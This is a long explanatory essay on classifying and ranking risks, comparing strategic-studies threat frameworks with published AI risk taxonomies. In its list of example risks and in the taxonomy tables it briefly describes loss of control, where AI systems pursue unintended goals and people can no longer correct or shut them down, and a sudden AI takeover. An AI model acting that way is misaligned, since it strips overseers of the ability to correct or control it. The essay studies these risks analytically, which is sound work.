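# Classifying AI risks by how well they are understood, and whether they can be ranked on one severity scale

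## What it means to classify a risk and what it means to rank one

Risk classification sorts possible harms into groups by features they share, such as their cause, the people they would hurt or how well people understand them. Risk ranking orders harms from worst to least bad on some measure. Governments, insurers, armies and engineers do both, often in the same document. Readers easily mistake a classification for a ranking, because a table with a "severity" column looks like a ranking.

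Strategic studies, the study of military power and the dangers states face, sorts threats by type, severity, likelihood, how soon they could arrive and how well they are understood. Artificial intelligence is an obvious candidate for the same treatment, because lists of the harms it might cause range from phone scams to human extinction, and people who set budgets or write laws want to know which is worst. Whether a single severity ranking can tell them that without distorting their priorities depends on what several ordinary words mean.

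### The basic terms

Suppose a family buys an old house and writes down what could go wrong with it. The figures are invented.

| Risk | Severity | Likelihood within ten years | Time frame | Comprehension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electrical fire | Loss of a £300,000 house, possibly deaths | 1% | Any night, over in an hour | Good: an electrician tested the wiring |
| Bicycle theft | £600 | 50% | Any day, over in minutes | Good: the police publish local figures |
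| Roof rot | £15,000 of repairs | 80% | Already under way, takes years | Good: a surveyor measured it |
| Cracked wall | Anything from £200 of filler to the loss of the house | No good estimate | Unknown | Poor: nobody has examined it |

Each row is a risk, meaning a possible harm described by what could happen, how bad it would be and how uncertain it is. In the wide sense, a threat is any source of possible harm, so the wiring and an earthquake are both threats. In strategic studies, a threat is usually an actor with the intent and the capability to do harm, so the bicycle thief would be the only threat on this list.

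Severity, or seriousness, is how bad the harm would be if it happened. It doesn't depend on likelihood, so a house fire is just as severe at a 1% chance as at 0.01%. Likelihood is the probability that the harm happens within a stated period. The period matters because a 1% chance per night makes a fire far more likely than a 1% chance per year.

Time frame covers both when a harm could begin and how long it would take to unfold. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two ways AI could cause a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. One is a sudden, decisive event, such as a takeover by a system far more capable than people. The other is a build-up of smaller disruptions that weakens institutions and markets until a modest shock makes them collapse. Both could end equally badly, but the slow one leaves people more time to notice and respond, and also more time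 to get used to the harm.

Comprehension is how well people understand a risk's causes, likelihood and consequences, judged by the quality of their evidence. The closest concept in mainstream risk analysis is in the *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018). One of its ways of describing a risk has three parts: the specified consequences, a measure of uncertainty about them (typically a probability), and the background knowledge behind both, including a judgement of how strong that knowledge is. In the cracked wall row, there is almost no background knowledge.

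The same committee concluded from earlier attempts that agreement on a single set of definitions was unrealistic, and the word "risk" itself is the one people agree on least. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common technical meanings, including the unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its expectation value, which is the probability multiplied by some measure of severity. The expectation-value meaning entered risk analysis with an American study of reactor safety in 1975 and is now standard in many disciplines.

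The rot has an expected cost of 0.8 × £15,000 = £12,000, the theft £300, and the fire £3,000 plus whatever value the family puts on avoiding a 1% chance of deaths. The fire is much more severe than the rot, but the rot has the higher expected cost unless the family values avoiding that chance of deaths at more than £9,000. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about "the biggest AI risk", because one means the worst outcome and the other means the largest expected loss.

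### Probability and confidence

EA Forum's *Credal resilience* gives 50% as a reasonable estimate of the chance of heads for each of two coins. Someone has tossed the first coin thousands of times and found it fair. Nobody has tossed or examined the second, which might favour heads or tails.

Suppose each coin is tossed once and lands heads. The estimate for the fair coin should stay where it was. The estimate for the unexamined coin should rise, because a head is some evidence of a bias towards heads. How far it rises depends on the starting assumptions. If every possible bias is treated as equally likely at the start, Laplace's rule gives the chance of another head as (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n tosses. For the unexamined coin, one head moves the estimate from 1/2 to 2/3. For a coin with 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, one more head moves it from 50% to about 50.005%.

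The 50% is a probability, and confidence is how much one can rely on it. Comprehension covers everything people know about a risk, while confidence applies to a single estimate. For example, the family can be very sure what a fire would do to the house but much less sure of the 1%.

Some philosophers think a belief about the unexamined coin should be recorded as a range rather than a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes this approach, in which the fair coin gets exactly 0.5 and the unexamined one gets the whole range from 0 to 1. Conflicting evidence can also make the range wide, as when two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased, so the width is not a reliable measure of ignorance. Defenders of single numbers reply that the two coins already differ in how far each estimate would move after a toss.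 On either view, a ranking that uses only single-number estimates will place the two coins level.

Analysts can judge something likely and still have low confidence in that judgement. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) describes how CIA director Michael Hayden briefed President George W. Bush in 2007 on a suspected nuclear reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. The analysts were virtually certain that the site belonged to a weapons programme, but Hayden presented the judgement with "low confidence" because they could not find the programme's other parts, such as a reprocessing plant. Bush decided against a strike. In January 2025 the CIA made a weaker judgement, also with low confidence, that a research-related origin of the COVID pandemic was "more likely than a natural origin" (CBS News, *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak*).

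Readers do get muddled. A paper from National Intelligence University records that senior officials' questions revealed confusion when a likelihood and a confidence level appeared in the same sentence. The rules for American intelligence agencies, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), forbid that combination. (The CIA's public sentence about COVID arguably broke the rule, though "more likely than" is a comparison and does not appear on the list of approved likelihood terms.)

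Climate scientists face the same problem. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) told authors for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change not to interpret confidence as a probability, and not to write "about as likely as not", which stands for a probability of 33% to 66%, when they meant that they did not know. An author following this advice would give a probability for the fair coin and describe how little evidence there is about the other coin.

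Confidence can be low for different reasons, and Friedman and Zeckhauser name three things it might refer to. The first is the reliability of the available evidence, or how far a judgement rests on facts about the case rather than prior assumptions. The second is the range of reasonable opinion, or how widely informed people could differ. When Barack Obama asked advisers whether Osama bin Laden was in the compound at Abbottabad, the head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance at 95% and the agency's deputy director put it at 60%. The third is responsiveness to new information, or how much the estimate would be likely to change with further work. By spring 2011 analysts had run out of practical ways to learn more about Abbottabad, and waiting risked losing the target. The reactor at al-Kibar was years from producing weapons-grade material, so waiting carried little risk.

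Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether professionals use these distinctions by giving 223 officers and officials at the US National War College three imaginary decisions, including a hostage rescue. They randomly varied the stated probability (60% or 75% in the rescue) and each of the three descriptions of confidence. All three descriptions influenced how the participants judged the decisions. Because the scenarios were short and written, we can't infer much from the result about how strongly confidence would influence decisions in a real crisis. But it is decent evidence that decision makers want to know more than a probability. When experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or on how actions lead to outcomes, the usual term is deep uncertainty.

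### Four AI risks

Four risks serve as examples from here on. They differ on nearly every dimension in the family's table.

- AI-enabled fraud is theft by deception in which the criminal uses AI, for instance to clone a relative's voice on the phone. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* describes growing use in scams of deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made imitations of real people.
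- AI help with biological weapons means that a model supplies knowledge or guidance that someone lacked and needed to make or spread a dangerous pathogen or toxin. In 2025, as AAP also reports, several companies released models with stronger safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices.
- Loss of control over misaligned AI systems means that systems pursue goals their developers and users did not intend, and that people can no longer correct them or switch them off. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the assessment of this risk as a research area of its own, apart from ordinary system evaluations.
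- Concentration of power through AI means that a small group, such as a company, a government or a faction inside one, uses AI to gain power that nobody else can check. It could happen in a week, through a coup, or over decades of commercial success.

### Sorting, ordering and measuring

A taxonomy sorts risks into classes, but it need not rank those classes by importance. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, the International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large group of experts, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It groups harms by how they come about, so malicious use includes both a scam that empties one bank account and a biological weapon that could cause an epidemic. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* shows that malfunctions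 likewise include loss of control alongside fabricated facts and faulty code.

A ranking also needs a measure on which to compare things. A single severity ranking places every risk above, below or level with every other. The family can rank fire, rot and theft this way, but they cannot place the cracked wall, because it might be less severe than the theft or as severe as the fire. They could guess, or they could leave the wall out until they know more. Leaving it out would give them a partial ranking, one in which some pairs are not compared.

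Leaving a pair uncompared is different from calling it a tie. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's test, a small improvement to one side breaks a tie but does not settle a comparison that someone cannot make. If the family thought the wall and the roof exactly equal in severity, adding £100 to the cost of the roof repairs would make the roof the more severe problem. But they cannot compare the two, and the extra £100 does not help them decide which is worse.

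Rankings also depend on how the risks are classified. If risks are ranked by total damage, fraud will rank higher as one entry than if it is split into six, because fraud as a whole does more damage than any one type, such as voice-cloning scams. Definitions can also exclude risks altogether. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines a catastrophe as "a single decisive event". A list built on that definition excludes a slow collapse, even a complete one.

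An ordinal scale, such as minor, severe, catastrophic, gives the order of its levels but not the distances between them. The gap between "minor" and "severe" might be a thousand times smaller than the gap between "severe" and "catastrophic". Numbering the levels 1, 2 and 3 does not change that, so arithmetic on these scores can mislead. Money, deaths and probabilities can be measured on scales that do have distances. For example, £15,000 is 25 times £600. The guidance from Mastrandrea and colleagues uses both kinds of scale. It rates confidence on five levels from "very low" to "very high", with no numbers attached, and defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66%.

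### What a ranking is for

People use risk rankings for at least three purposes: to describe danger, to divide money and attention, and to decide what to act on first. The example of the old house shows how much the ranking can differ from one purpose to another.

Fire is the worst of the risks the family understands. Most of their money should still go to the roof, because the wiring has already passed its test and a £30 smoke alarm provides much of the remaining protection for their lives, whereas the rot will cost thousands whatever they do. But first they should pay a surveyor £150 to look at the wall, because the result could change every other plan they have. These decisions are consistent. Severity alone determines which risk is worst, but deciding how to divide the money and what to do first also requires the likelihood of each risk, the cost and effect of each remedy, and some idea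 of the consequences of waiting.

Public bodies often combine classifying risks with ranking them. The British product-safety regulator OPSS defines risk-based regulation as regulation in which priorities follow from the results of risk assessment. There is good reason to link the two, because anyone with a fixed budget compares unlike harms whether or not they write the comparison down, and publishing a list at least lets others challenge it.

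Even if AI risks such as fraud, biological weapons, loss of control and concentration of power can be put in one order of severity, that order may be defensible for one use and not for another. It could be used to describe the danger, to divide money and attention, or to decide what to do first. As a description, it fails if the evidence cannot support the order. As a guide to spending, it fails if it draws money away from places where the money would prevent more harm. As a timetable, it fails if urgent or cheap work has to wait behind work on a more severe risk.

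## How strategic studies classifies threats

The criteria of type, severity, likelihood, time frame and comprehension come from different sources, and no founding text in strategic studies uses all five together to sort threats. Most of the work on type and severity comes from American defence strategy and military teaching. The usual way of judging likelihood comes from the study of enemies' intentions and capabilities. Intelligence agencies have done the most work on time frame and on how reliable estimates are.

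Barry Buzan's *People, States & Fear*, a book on national security first published in 1983, comes closest to a single source on how strategic studies classifies threats. Buzan, an international relations scholar, thinks a threat is more intense when it is more specific, closer in space and time, more probable and more serious in its consequences, and when history makes people perceive it as more threatening. An army massing on a border it crossed a generation ago meets all of these conditions, while a distant country's slow economic rise meets hardly any. Buzan uses intensity to judge when a government can legitimately invoke national security, but he gives no weights for combining the factors.

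Buzan's list covers severity, likelihood, time frame and specificity, which is whether a threat has a definite source and target. He handles type separately, by sorting threats into military, political, economic, societal and environmental sectors. The list does not include how well a threat is understood. Specificity does not measure this, because people can understand a diffuse threat such as air pollution much better than they understand the plans of a named enemy.

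### Type

In March 2005 the US National Defense Strategy divided the challenges facing the country into four classes.

- Traditional challenges come from states that use recognised armed forces in well-understood forms of conflict, such as a tank invasion.
- Irregular challenges come from opponents who use unconventional methods, such as terrorism and insurgency, against a stronger side.
- Catastrophic challenges involve weapons of mass destruction, or other means with similar effects.
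- Disruptive challenges come from adversaries who develop a breakthrough technology that cancels an American advantage.

The strategy was meant to get the Pentagon to prepare for more than traditional war, in which American forces already had a large lead. Its classes are based on different criteria. "Traditional" and "irregular" describe how an opponent fights, "catastrophic" describes how bad the result would be, and "disruptive" describes a change in technology. A terrorist group with a nuclear bomb would be both an irregular and a catastrophic challenge, and the strategy acknowledged that its classes overlap. How well a challenge is understood is also a criterion, because a traditional challenge must be well understood.

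The Marine Corps War College's *MCWAR Strategy Primer*, a textbook for American officers, divides threats more simply into actors, such as spies, terrorists and hostile states, and trends, such as pandemics and climate change. The distinction helps a government identify which tools could work, because it can deter or bargain with an actor but not with a virus.

Threat categories can also be drawn from survey answers. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, sent a questionnaire about long-range threats to 45 government organisations and heard back from 78% of them. Its staff grouped the answers into four categories: adversaries' political and military advances, dual-use technologies, weapons, and events and demographic changes. Categories made this way reflect what officials already worry about, so they're useful for dividing up work but are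 weak evidence about what they leave out.

### Severity

*Defensive Information Warfare*, a 1996 book by David Alberts, arranges attacks on computer systems from left to right by how serious their consequences are. The vast majority are on the left, where Alberts places "everyday" threats, which do some harm but do not endanger national security. Strategic threats, whose consequences could be catastrophic, occupy a small area on the right. Alberts draws the whole space with an irregular outline because nobody knows exactly where its boundaries are.

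The War College textbook instead classifies threats by the national interest they would damage. It puts survival interests at the top, followed by vital, important and peripheral ones. Its example of a survival interest is nuclear deterrence towards China, and its example of a vital one is access to the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the Gulf's oil. Foreign aid and most peacekeeping are peripheral. The ranking helps leaders decide how much cost and danger to accept, and governments generally pursue peripheral interests only when both are limited.

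Ranking threats by the interests they affect does not always rank them by harm. A minor leak of nuclear secrets affects a survival interest and a year-long closure of the Strait affects only a vital one, but the closure could easily do more damage.

### Likelihood

Analysts usually start with an enemy's intent and capability when they judge how likely it is to attack. The Marine Corps War College adds the defender's vulnerability and writes the formula as "intent + capability + vulnerability = threat". When researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, assess terrorist groups, they use a group's access to its chosen targets as the third term.

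The plus signs in the textbook's formula are misleading. France could destroy American cities with nuclear missiles, and the cities are vulnerable to them, but France has no intent to attack. If intent, capability and vulnerability are each scored from 0 to 10 and added, France scores 0 + 10 + 10 = 20, while an enemy with 6 on each factor scores 18. Multiplying the scores instead gives France 0 and the enemy 216, which fits the textbook's explanation that capability without intent does not inherently make a threat.

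The model also mixes likelihood with severity. The textbook uses it to judge the "potential severity" of a threat, but intent mostly affects whether an attack happens, while capability and vulnerability affect both whether it succeeds and how much damage it does. The model is of little use for trends such as pandemics, which have no intent to assess.

American intelligence agencies have a separate vocabulary for probability. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203) defines seven bands, from "almost no chance" (1% to 5%) to "almost certain" (95% to 99%). "Likely" means 55% to 80%, so an American analyst can use the word for a probability below the 66% that the climate panel's guidance requires.

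Strategists disagree about how much likelihood should determine what they prepare for. An article in Military Strategy Magazine describes a school of thought whose supporters want American forces shaped for sustained irregular warfare and accuse the Pentagon of failing to plan for the most likely scenarios. The article argues that their programme would improve language skills and small-unit tactics but leave the country less prepared for rare, demanding conventional wars. Both sides could accept the same probabilities, since they disagree about how much weight to give a likely small war against an unlikely big one.

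### Time frame

Threats on this dimension range from an attack expected within hours to a danger that may be decades off or has no expected date. The GAO survey covered threats that might arise in roughly five years or more, or at an unknown time.

Intelligence services traditionally make a similar distinction between strategic and tactical warnings. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) explains that a strategic warning concerns the emergence of an important threat that requires action to deter it or defend against it, while a tactical warning concerns the timing, method, perpetrators or targets of a near-term attack. A government might respond to a strategic warning by changing its budgets and alliances, and to a tactical one by moving troops or closing an airport.

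Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, argues for phasing out both terms because intelligence professionals use them inconsistently. The distinction still matters under other names, because a government can build a defence against a new kind of missile if it learns of it ten years ahead, but not if it first learns of it from radar.

### Comprehension

Of the five dimensions, comprehension has the weakest basis in strategic studies. Directive 203 comes closest to making it a formal dimension. It lets analysts base their confidence on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of their sources and their understanding of the topic. But analysts apply these ratings to single judgements, and no comparable doctrine has them rate whole threats by how well people understand them.

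A good example of the well-understood end comes from Foreign Affairs and International Trade Canada's *Video Interview Barry Buzan*, archived in 2006. Buzan points out that scientists know how often rocks of various sizes hit the Earth and increasingly know where the rocks are. He says that a person is more likely to die from an impact than in an aircraft, and that the technology to do something about it exists, yet no country treats asteroids as a security problem. (Both points have aged. Astronomers have since found most of the largest nearby asteroids and ruled out an impact from them any time soon, and in 2022 NASA deliberately knocked a small one off its course.)

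The least understood threats include weapons nobody has built and attacks nobody has tried. How well a threat is understood should inform the choice between acting on it and studying it further, provided there is time to use the findings.

### Nuclear war, terrorism and cyber-espionage

The table places three threats to the United States on all five dimensions. The entries are rough, and the likelihoods are for the next twelve months.

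| Threat | Type in the 2005 scheme | Severity | Likelihood | Time frame | Comprehension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear war with Russia | Catastrophic, with traditional elements | Tens of millions of deaths or more | Low, with no agreed figure | Could begin any day; blast deaths within hours, famine over years | Good on what the weapons do, poor on the chance of war |
| Terrorist attack | Irregular | Usually few deaths; nearly 3,000 on 11 September 2001 | Almost certain for a small attack | Could begin any day; over in minutes or hours | Good on small attacks, poor on rare ones with weapons of mass destruction |
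| Cyber-espionage | None fits well; disruptive is closest | Stolen secrets, few or no direct deaths | Certain | Already under way; effects may take years to appear | Good on methods, poor on scale and consequences |

Nuclear war ranks first in severity, measured in deaths, followed by terrorism and then cyber-espionage. Ranking the three by likelihood reverses that order. Terrorism ranks first in how quickly most of its harm unfolds, followed by nuclear war and then cyber-espionage. The threats can't be ranked by type.

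The three threats can be only partly ranked by how well they are understood. Terrorism is the best understood, because small attacks are frequent enough for researchers to count and compare. Nuclear war and espionage are hard to rank against each other. Physicists know a great deal about nuclear explosions, but no war between two nuclear powers has ever gone nuclear, so there are no past cases from which to estimate the chance that one will. Governments know that espionage is happening, but a victim can count only the thefts it has discovered and may never learn what a rival did with the stolen plans.

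The order also depends on how severity is measured. If the measure is military advantage, the theft of a fighter aircraft's design might rank above a bombing that kills ten people.

Governments still have to divide money among such threats. National Security Memorandum 13, the Biden administration's main counterterrorism strategy, directed attention and resources using "a risk-based prioritization framework," as quoted in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone*. RAND's proposal for the same problem first assesses each group's intent, capabilities and access, then prioritizes whatever would bring the danger of a major attack close to zero. It uses severity to set the goal and likelihood to guide the work. This is reasonable within counterterrorism, where the harms are similar, but it provides no way to compare the severity of a bombing with that of a stolen design.

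Du Mont (2019), writing for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, observes that intelligence agencies have consistent frameworks for assessing threats and train their analysts to use them, but that there is no broadly accepted method for assessing the risks to a national security strategy as a whole.

### Warning about threats that are possible but poorly understood

Suppose analysts put the chance of an invasion this year at 3%. If they report only the most likely outcome, they will predict peace. Across 100 such reports, they would be right about 97 times, but their government would be unprepared for the three or so invasions that occurred.

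Warning analysts try to correct for this. Drawing on existing literature and consultations with practitioners, Proctor finds that warning requires a mindset focused on "possibilities over probabilities", rather than the usual habit of settling on a most likely assessment and keeping it. He divides the work into four functions, which a hypothetical anti-satellite weapon can illustrate.

1. In exploratory warning, analysts survey the whole range of threats, including ones with little evidence behind them. They might ask what a hostile state would need in order to disable satellites, so that planners can consider backups.
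2. In transition warning, they watch a specific threat for signs of change, such as a test launch, and tell officials when to put a plan into effect.
3. In dynamic warning, they help commanders position forces during a crisis that is already moving.
4. In explicit warning, they make sure that somebody with the authority to act has received the message and understood it.

Under this approach, somebody keeps watching a poorly understood threat, even without a reliable probability for it, and decides in advance which signs would justify doing more. Proctor's evidence comes from documents and practitioners, so it supports his account of what good warning involves but doesn't measure how many surprises his system would prevent.

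Almost any threat is possible, so planners need a way to sort novel threats before they have good probabilities. Jackson and Frelinger offer one in *Emerging Threats and Security Planning*. Planners should first ask whether a new threat is a niche one that existing security can cover. A strange way of hiding an ordinary bomb might qualify, because guards already search for bombs. A threat needs its own priority if it exposes a significant new vulnerability, or if its probability or consequences set it apart from familiar threats. Among the threats that need their own priority, Jackson and Frelinger would give most attention to the ones attackers could carry out most easily. This approach lets planners learn about new threats without responding to every one. It works less well for threats that are hard to carry out but would be ruinous if they succeeded, because ease of execution doesn't measure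 severity.

An accurate warning can also have no effect. Ikani separately assesses how accurate and timely the analysts were, how well their warnings were communicated, and how receptive leaders were. She used 23 public records to examine British warnings about COVID-19, American warnings about Russian interference in the 2016 election, and European Union warnings before Russia annexed Crimea. Performance often varied across the three dimensions within a single case. Ikani chose the cases as illustrations, so they show that good analysis can occur without a good response, but not how often this happens.

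### Gray's case against categories

Colin Gray, a British-American strategist who advised both governments, thought his colleagues should stop sorting threats into broad classes. *Categorical Confusion* (Gray, 2012) criticizes the division between irregular and traditional challenges in particular, because real wars rarely fit only one class. Gray thought adding a "hybrid" class didn't help much, because mixed wars have always been common and a strategist learns little about what to do by identifying one.

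Gray worries that labelling a conflict encourages governments to respond "in category". For example, a government that calls a war irregular might send counterinsurgency experts and overlook the neighbouring state whose regular army supplies the insurgents. It would then have narrowed its own options before the enemy had acted. Gray thinks strategists should start from the general theory of strategy, which concerns the use of force for political ends in any period, and then study the particular case. He thinks the same theory can explain the British, Soviet and American wars in Afghanistan, despite their very different political settings.

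There are decent replies to Gray's criticism of categories, some of them in his own text. He accepts that the word "hybrid" usefully alerts people to mixed cases, and that a grounding in general theory can limit the harm categories do. A defence ministry also cannot use a general theory to decide whether to hire Pashto speakers or build missile-warning satellites. Officials need to group the dangers somehow to make that choice, even if the groups are crude.

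Gray's objection is strongest against mutually exclusive categories. Rating a threat on several dimensions avoids much of it, because a war can involve both guerrillas and tanks without anyone having to choose a single label. But his two other complaints apply to dimensions too. He says that deciding what counts as a threat takes a lot of guesswork, and he calls putting threats in order "more an art than a science". Neither the doctrine of intent and capability nor the ladder of interests refutes him on that.

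### Securitization

Ole Wæver raises a different challenge, about where threats come from, in *On Security* (1995). He treats security as a speech act, meaning that saying the word performs an action, much as saying "I promise" creates a promise. A leader who calls migration a security threat is asking for permission to treat it differently from ordinary political issues. Wæver, Buzan and their colleagues in Copenhagen call this process securitization.

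In the Foreign Affairs and International Trade Canada interview, Buzan describes how something becomes a security issue. Somebody names an existential threat to something a group values highly and demands emergency measures. This succeeds only if enough people accept it. Americans eventually stopped accepting the case for the Vietnam War, and the West's fear of the Soviet Union, which Buzan thinks was probably justified, faded within four or five years. By this definition, a military activity may not be a security issue. For example, Denmark's peacekeeping in Bosnia was part of its normal foreign policy.

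Uygur and Sever (2025) go further in *Rethinking the Concept of Threat*. They argue that threats "do not simply exist" and that political actors craft them, often to dominate or exclude others. Their examples are the weapons programme that Iraq was wrongly said to have in 2003, and the treatment of migrants as dangerous despite evidence that they don't commit a disproportionate share of crime.

Knudsen, in *Post-Copenhagen Security Studies*, argues that the field should study the real dangers of recurrent conflict between large organised groups. *Defining 'Security'* makes a related point using the *Titanic*, which was never perfectly safe from icebergs, boiler explosions or torpedoes, however secure its passengers felt. The ship's safety was a matter of degree and changed over time.

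Knudsen and the *Titanic* example are persuasive against the strong version. Uygur and Sever's best cases depend on the distinction they reject, between perceived and objective threats, because the Iraqi weapons programme was a false alarm only if there was a fact about whether the weapons existed. Buzan keeps the distinction. He studies how closely the threats people accept match what one might think of as objective threats, and asteroids interest him because the match was so poor. These cases provide good support for his more modest claim that public alarm is an unreliable guide to danger, which is a good reason not to judge a threat's severity by the attention it receives.

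Securitization theorists also point out that ranking threats by severity requires deciding whose security counts, which better measurement would not settle. Wæver describes a move during the 1980s from the security of the state towards the security of people, which depends on things like economic welfare and cultural identity as well as borders. A secret police force may protect a government from a coup while endangering the citizens it watches, so it would rank low among threats to the state and high among threats to its people.

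## How AI risk taxonomies compare with the five dimensions

Researchers have published dozens of taxonomies of AI risks, most of which sort risks mainly by type. Of seven prominent taxonomies, two grade severity, one separates sudden harms from gradual ones, and none sorts risks by likelihood or by how well people understand them. Anyone using one of these taxonomies to rank risks has to find most of the necessary information elsewhere. The way the taxonomy divides risks into classes can also move a risk several places up or down the ranking.

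### Sorting by cause

The largest catalogue of AI risks is the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Slattery, Saeri and colleagues built it because earlier lists often used one word, such as "privacy", for different harms (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024). They searched for published taxonomies, extracted the risks and sorted them. The collection keeps growing, and Slattery, Saeri and colleagues now count 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks (*The AI risk repository*, 2026).

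The team needed two taxonomies because some of the lists they collected described how harm comes about and others described particular hazards. Coders using the causal taxonomy answer three questions about each risk, and can answer "other" when the source is unclear.

- Entity: does a human or an AI system cause the harm?
- Intent: is the harm an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal?
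- Timing: does the problem arise before or after the system's deployment?

Timing in this sense is not time frame. "After deployment" could mean next Tuesday or 2060.

The domain taxonomy sorts the same risks by hazard. Its seven domains are discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. They contain 24 subdomains, including exposure to toxic content and the welfare of AI systems.

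Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their database does not record a risk's impact or likelihood, whether it is near-term or long-term, or whether the harm would consist of deaths, lost money or something else. An expert who reviewed a draft suggested recording severity and probability because both matter for policy, but the team left that for later. The omission is a little odd because, although only eight of the 65 documents in the 2025 edition define risk explicitly, six of those eight combine probability with severity.

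The domain taxonomy started from a 2022 list of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, who marked each risk as "observed" or "anticipated". This was a crude measure of evidence, and the MIT taxonomy has no equivalent. Such labels can go out of date quickly, as happened with fraud, which they marked as anticipated.

The number of entries for a risk measures how much taxonomies cover it, so it should not be used as a substitute for severity. Competitive dynamics, meaning races between developers or states that lead them to release unsafe systems, account for about 1% of the entries. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed experts using the MIT subdomains, and competitive dynamics still came out among the five most severe.

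The International AI Safety Report 2026 has only three classes of risk, and IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists eight risks under them. Malicious use covers crime, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. Malfunctions cover unreliability and loss of control, and systemic risks cover the labour market and human autonomy. Concentration of power is not among the eight, so a ranking based on this list would omit it.

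The experts behind the report describe understanding the severity and likelihood of AI risks as essential for managing them, in a passage quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. But the report's three categories do not grade risks on either. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *International AI safety report 2026*, says the report brings together scientific evidence without recommending policies. Any information about the strength of that evidence is in the text, not in a risk's category.

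Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, use three similar classes: misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. Systemic risks emerge from AI's effects on whole societies without anyone intending them. They sort risks by who or what is mainly responsible, since that suggests where to intervene. They also warn that most real cases will mix the three.

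The four example risks fit into these schemes roughly as follows.

| Risk | MIT causal taxonomy | MIT subdomain | International AI Safety Report | Grey and Segerie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-enabled fraud | Human, intentional, after deployment | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Malicious use | Misuse |
| AI help with biological weapons | Human, intentional, after deployment | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; also dangerous capabilities | Malicious use | Misuse |
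| Loss of control | AI, usually after deployment | AI pursuing its own goals | Malfunctions | Misalignment |
| Concentration of power | Mostly human, intent varies | Power centralization | Not listed; closest to systemic | Systemic |

Fraud and biological weapons get the same entry in three of the four columns. That makes sense if the aim is to find safeguards, because both involve a person misusing a model who has to be stopped, but it doesn't help in deciding which risk should get more money.

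### Grading severity

Grey and Segerie add three levels of severity to their three causes. Individual and local risks harm particular people or communities, such as the passengers of a self-driving car or a city that loses power. Catastrophic risks affect about 10% of the world's population but allow eventual recovery. Existential risks kill everyone or permanently prevent humanity from reaching its potential.

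There is a gap between the lower two levels. The local level stops at hundreds of thousands of people, while the catastrophic level starts at 10% of the world, or about 800 million. An attack that shut down every bank in Britain would affect nearly 70 million people, which is far too many for the local level but less than 1% of humanity. Grey and Segerie nonetheless count an attack that cripples one nation's financial system as catastrophic, so they seem to apply their threshold loosely in their examples.

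*Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), grades crises by how well a state can respond.

1. An emergency sets off a local response.
2. A disaster sets off a regional response.
3. A catastrophe requires the highest levels of state response, and the state cannot manage its effects at first, or mismanages them.
4. An existential event threatens to overwhelm every state's ability to respond, and ends in extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilization.

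On this scale, the bank attack is a catastrophe if the government has no backup plan and perhaps only a disaster if it does. Severity therefore depends partly on preparation, much as it does in the strategic formula for threats, which includes the defender's vulnerability. This shows officials a way to lower the grade, but it also makes risks harder to compare across countries, since the same virus would get a different grade in a country with more hospitals.

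The CNAS scale is also poorly suited to concentration of power, because a government that used AI to make itself impossible to remove would have little reason to declare a crisis and might have the situation well under control. Grey and Segerie's scale works better here because they count a permanent totalitarian regime as an existential outcome whether or not any state tries to prevent it.

### Sorting by pathway and mechanism

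Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, rates risks on seven dimensions at once. These differ from the dimensions used in strategic studies, though the approach is similar.

- Intent is whether the harm is deliberate or accidental.
- Competency is whether a system succeeds at something people don't want or fails at something they do want.
- Entity is whether the harm comes from humans, AI or a combination.
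- Polarity is whether one agent or the interaction of several produces it.
- Linearity is whether it follows a simple chain of events or involves feedback loops.
- Reach is whether the harm stays with those directly involved or spills over to others.
- Order is whether it is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one, such as political unrest after mass unemployment.

None of these measures how bad, likely or well understood a risk is. Chin wants to match risks with safeguards. Developers can guard against deliberate harm by checking who their customers are, for instance, while feedback loops require methods that examine a whole system instead of one part at a time.

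Chin describes the harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as caused intentionally by humans, with a capable model, through a simple and direct route. That seems reasonable, but Chin also labels the reach of such weapons "internalized", meaning that the harm mostly stays with people in the chain of activity. This label is hard to reconcile with a contagious pathogen, which would infect people with no connection to the attacker, the developer or the model.

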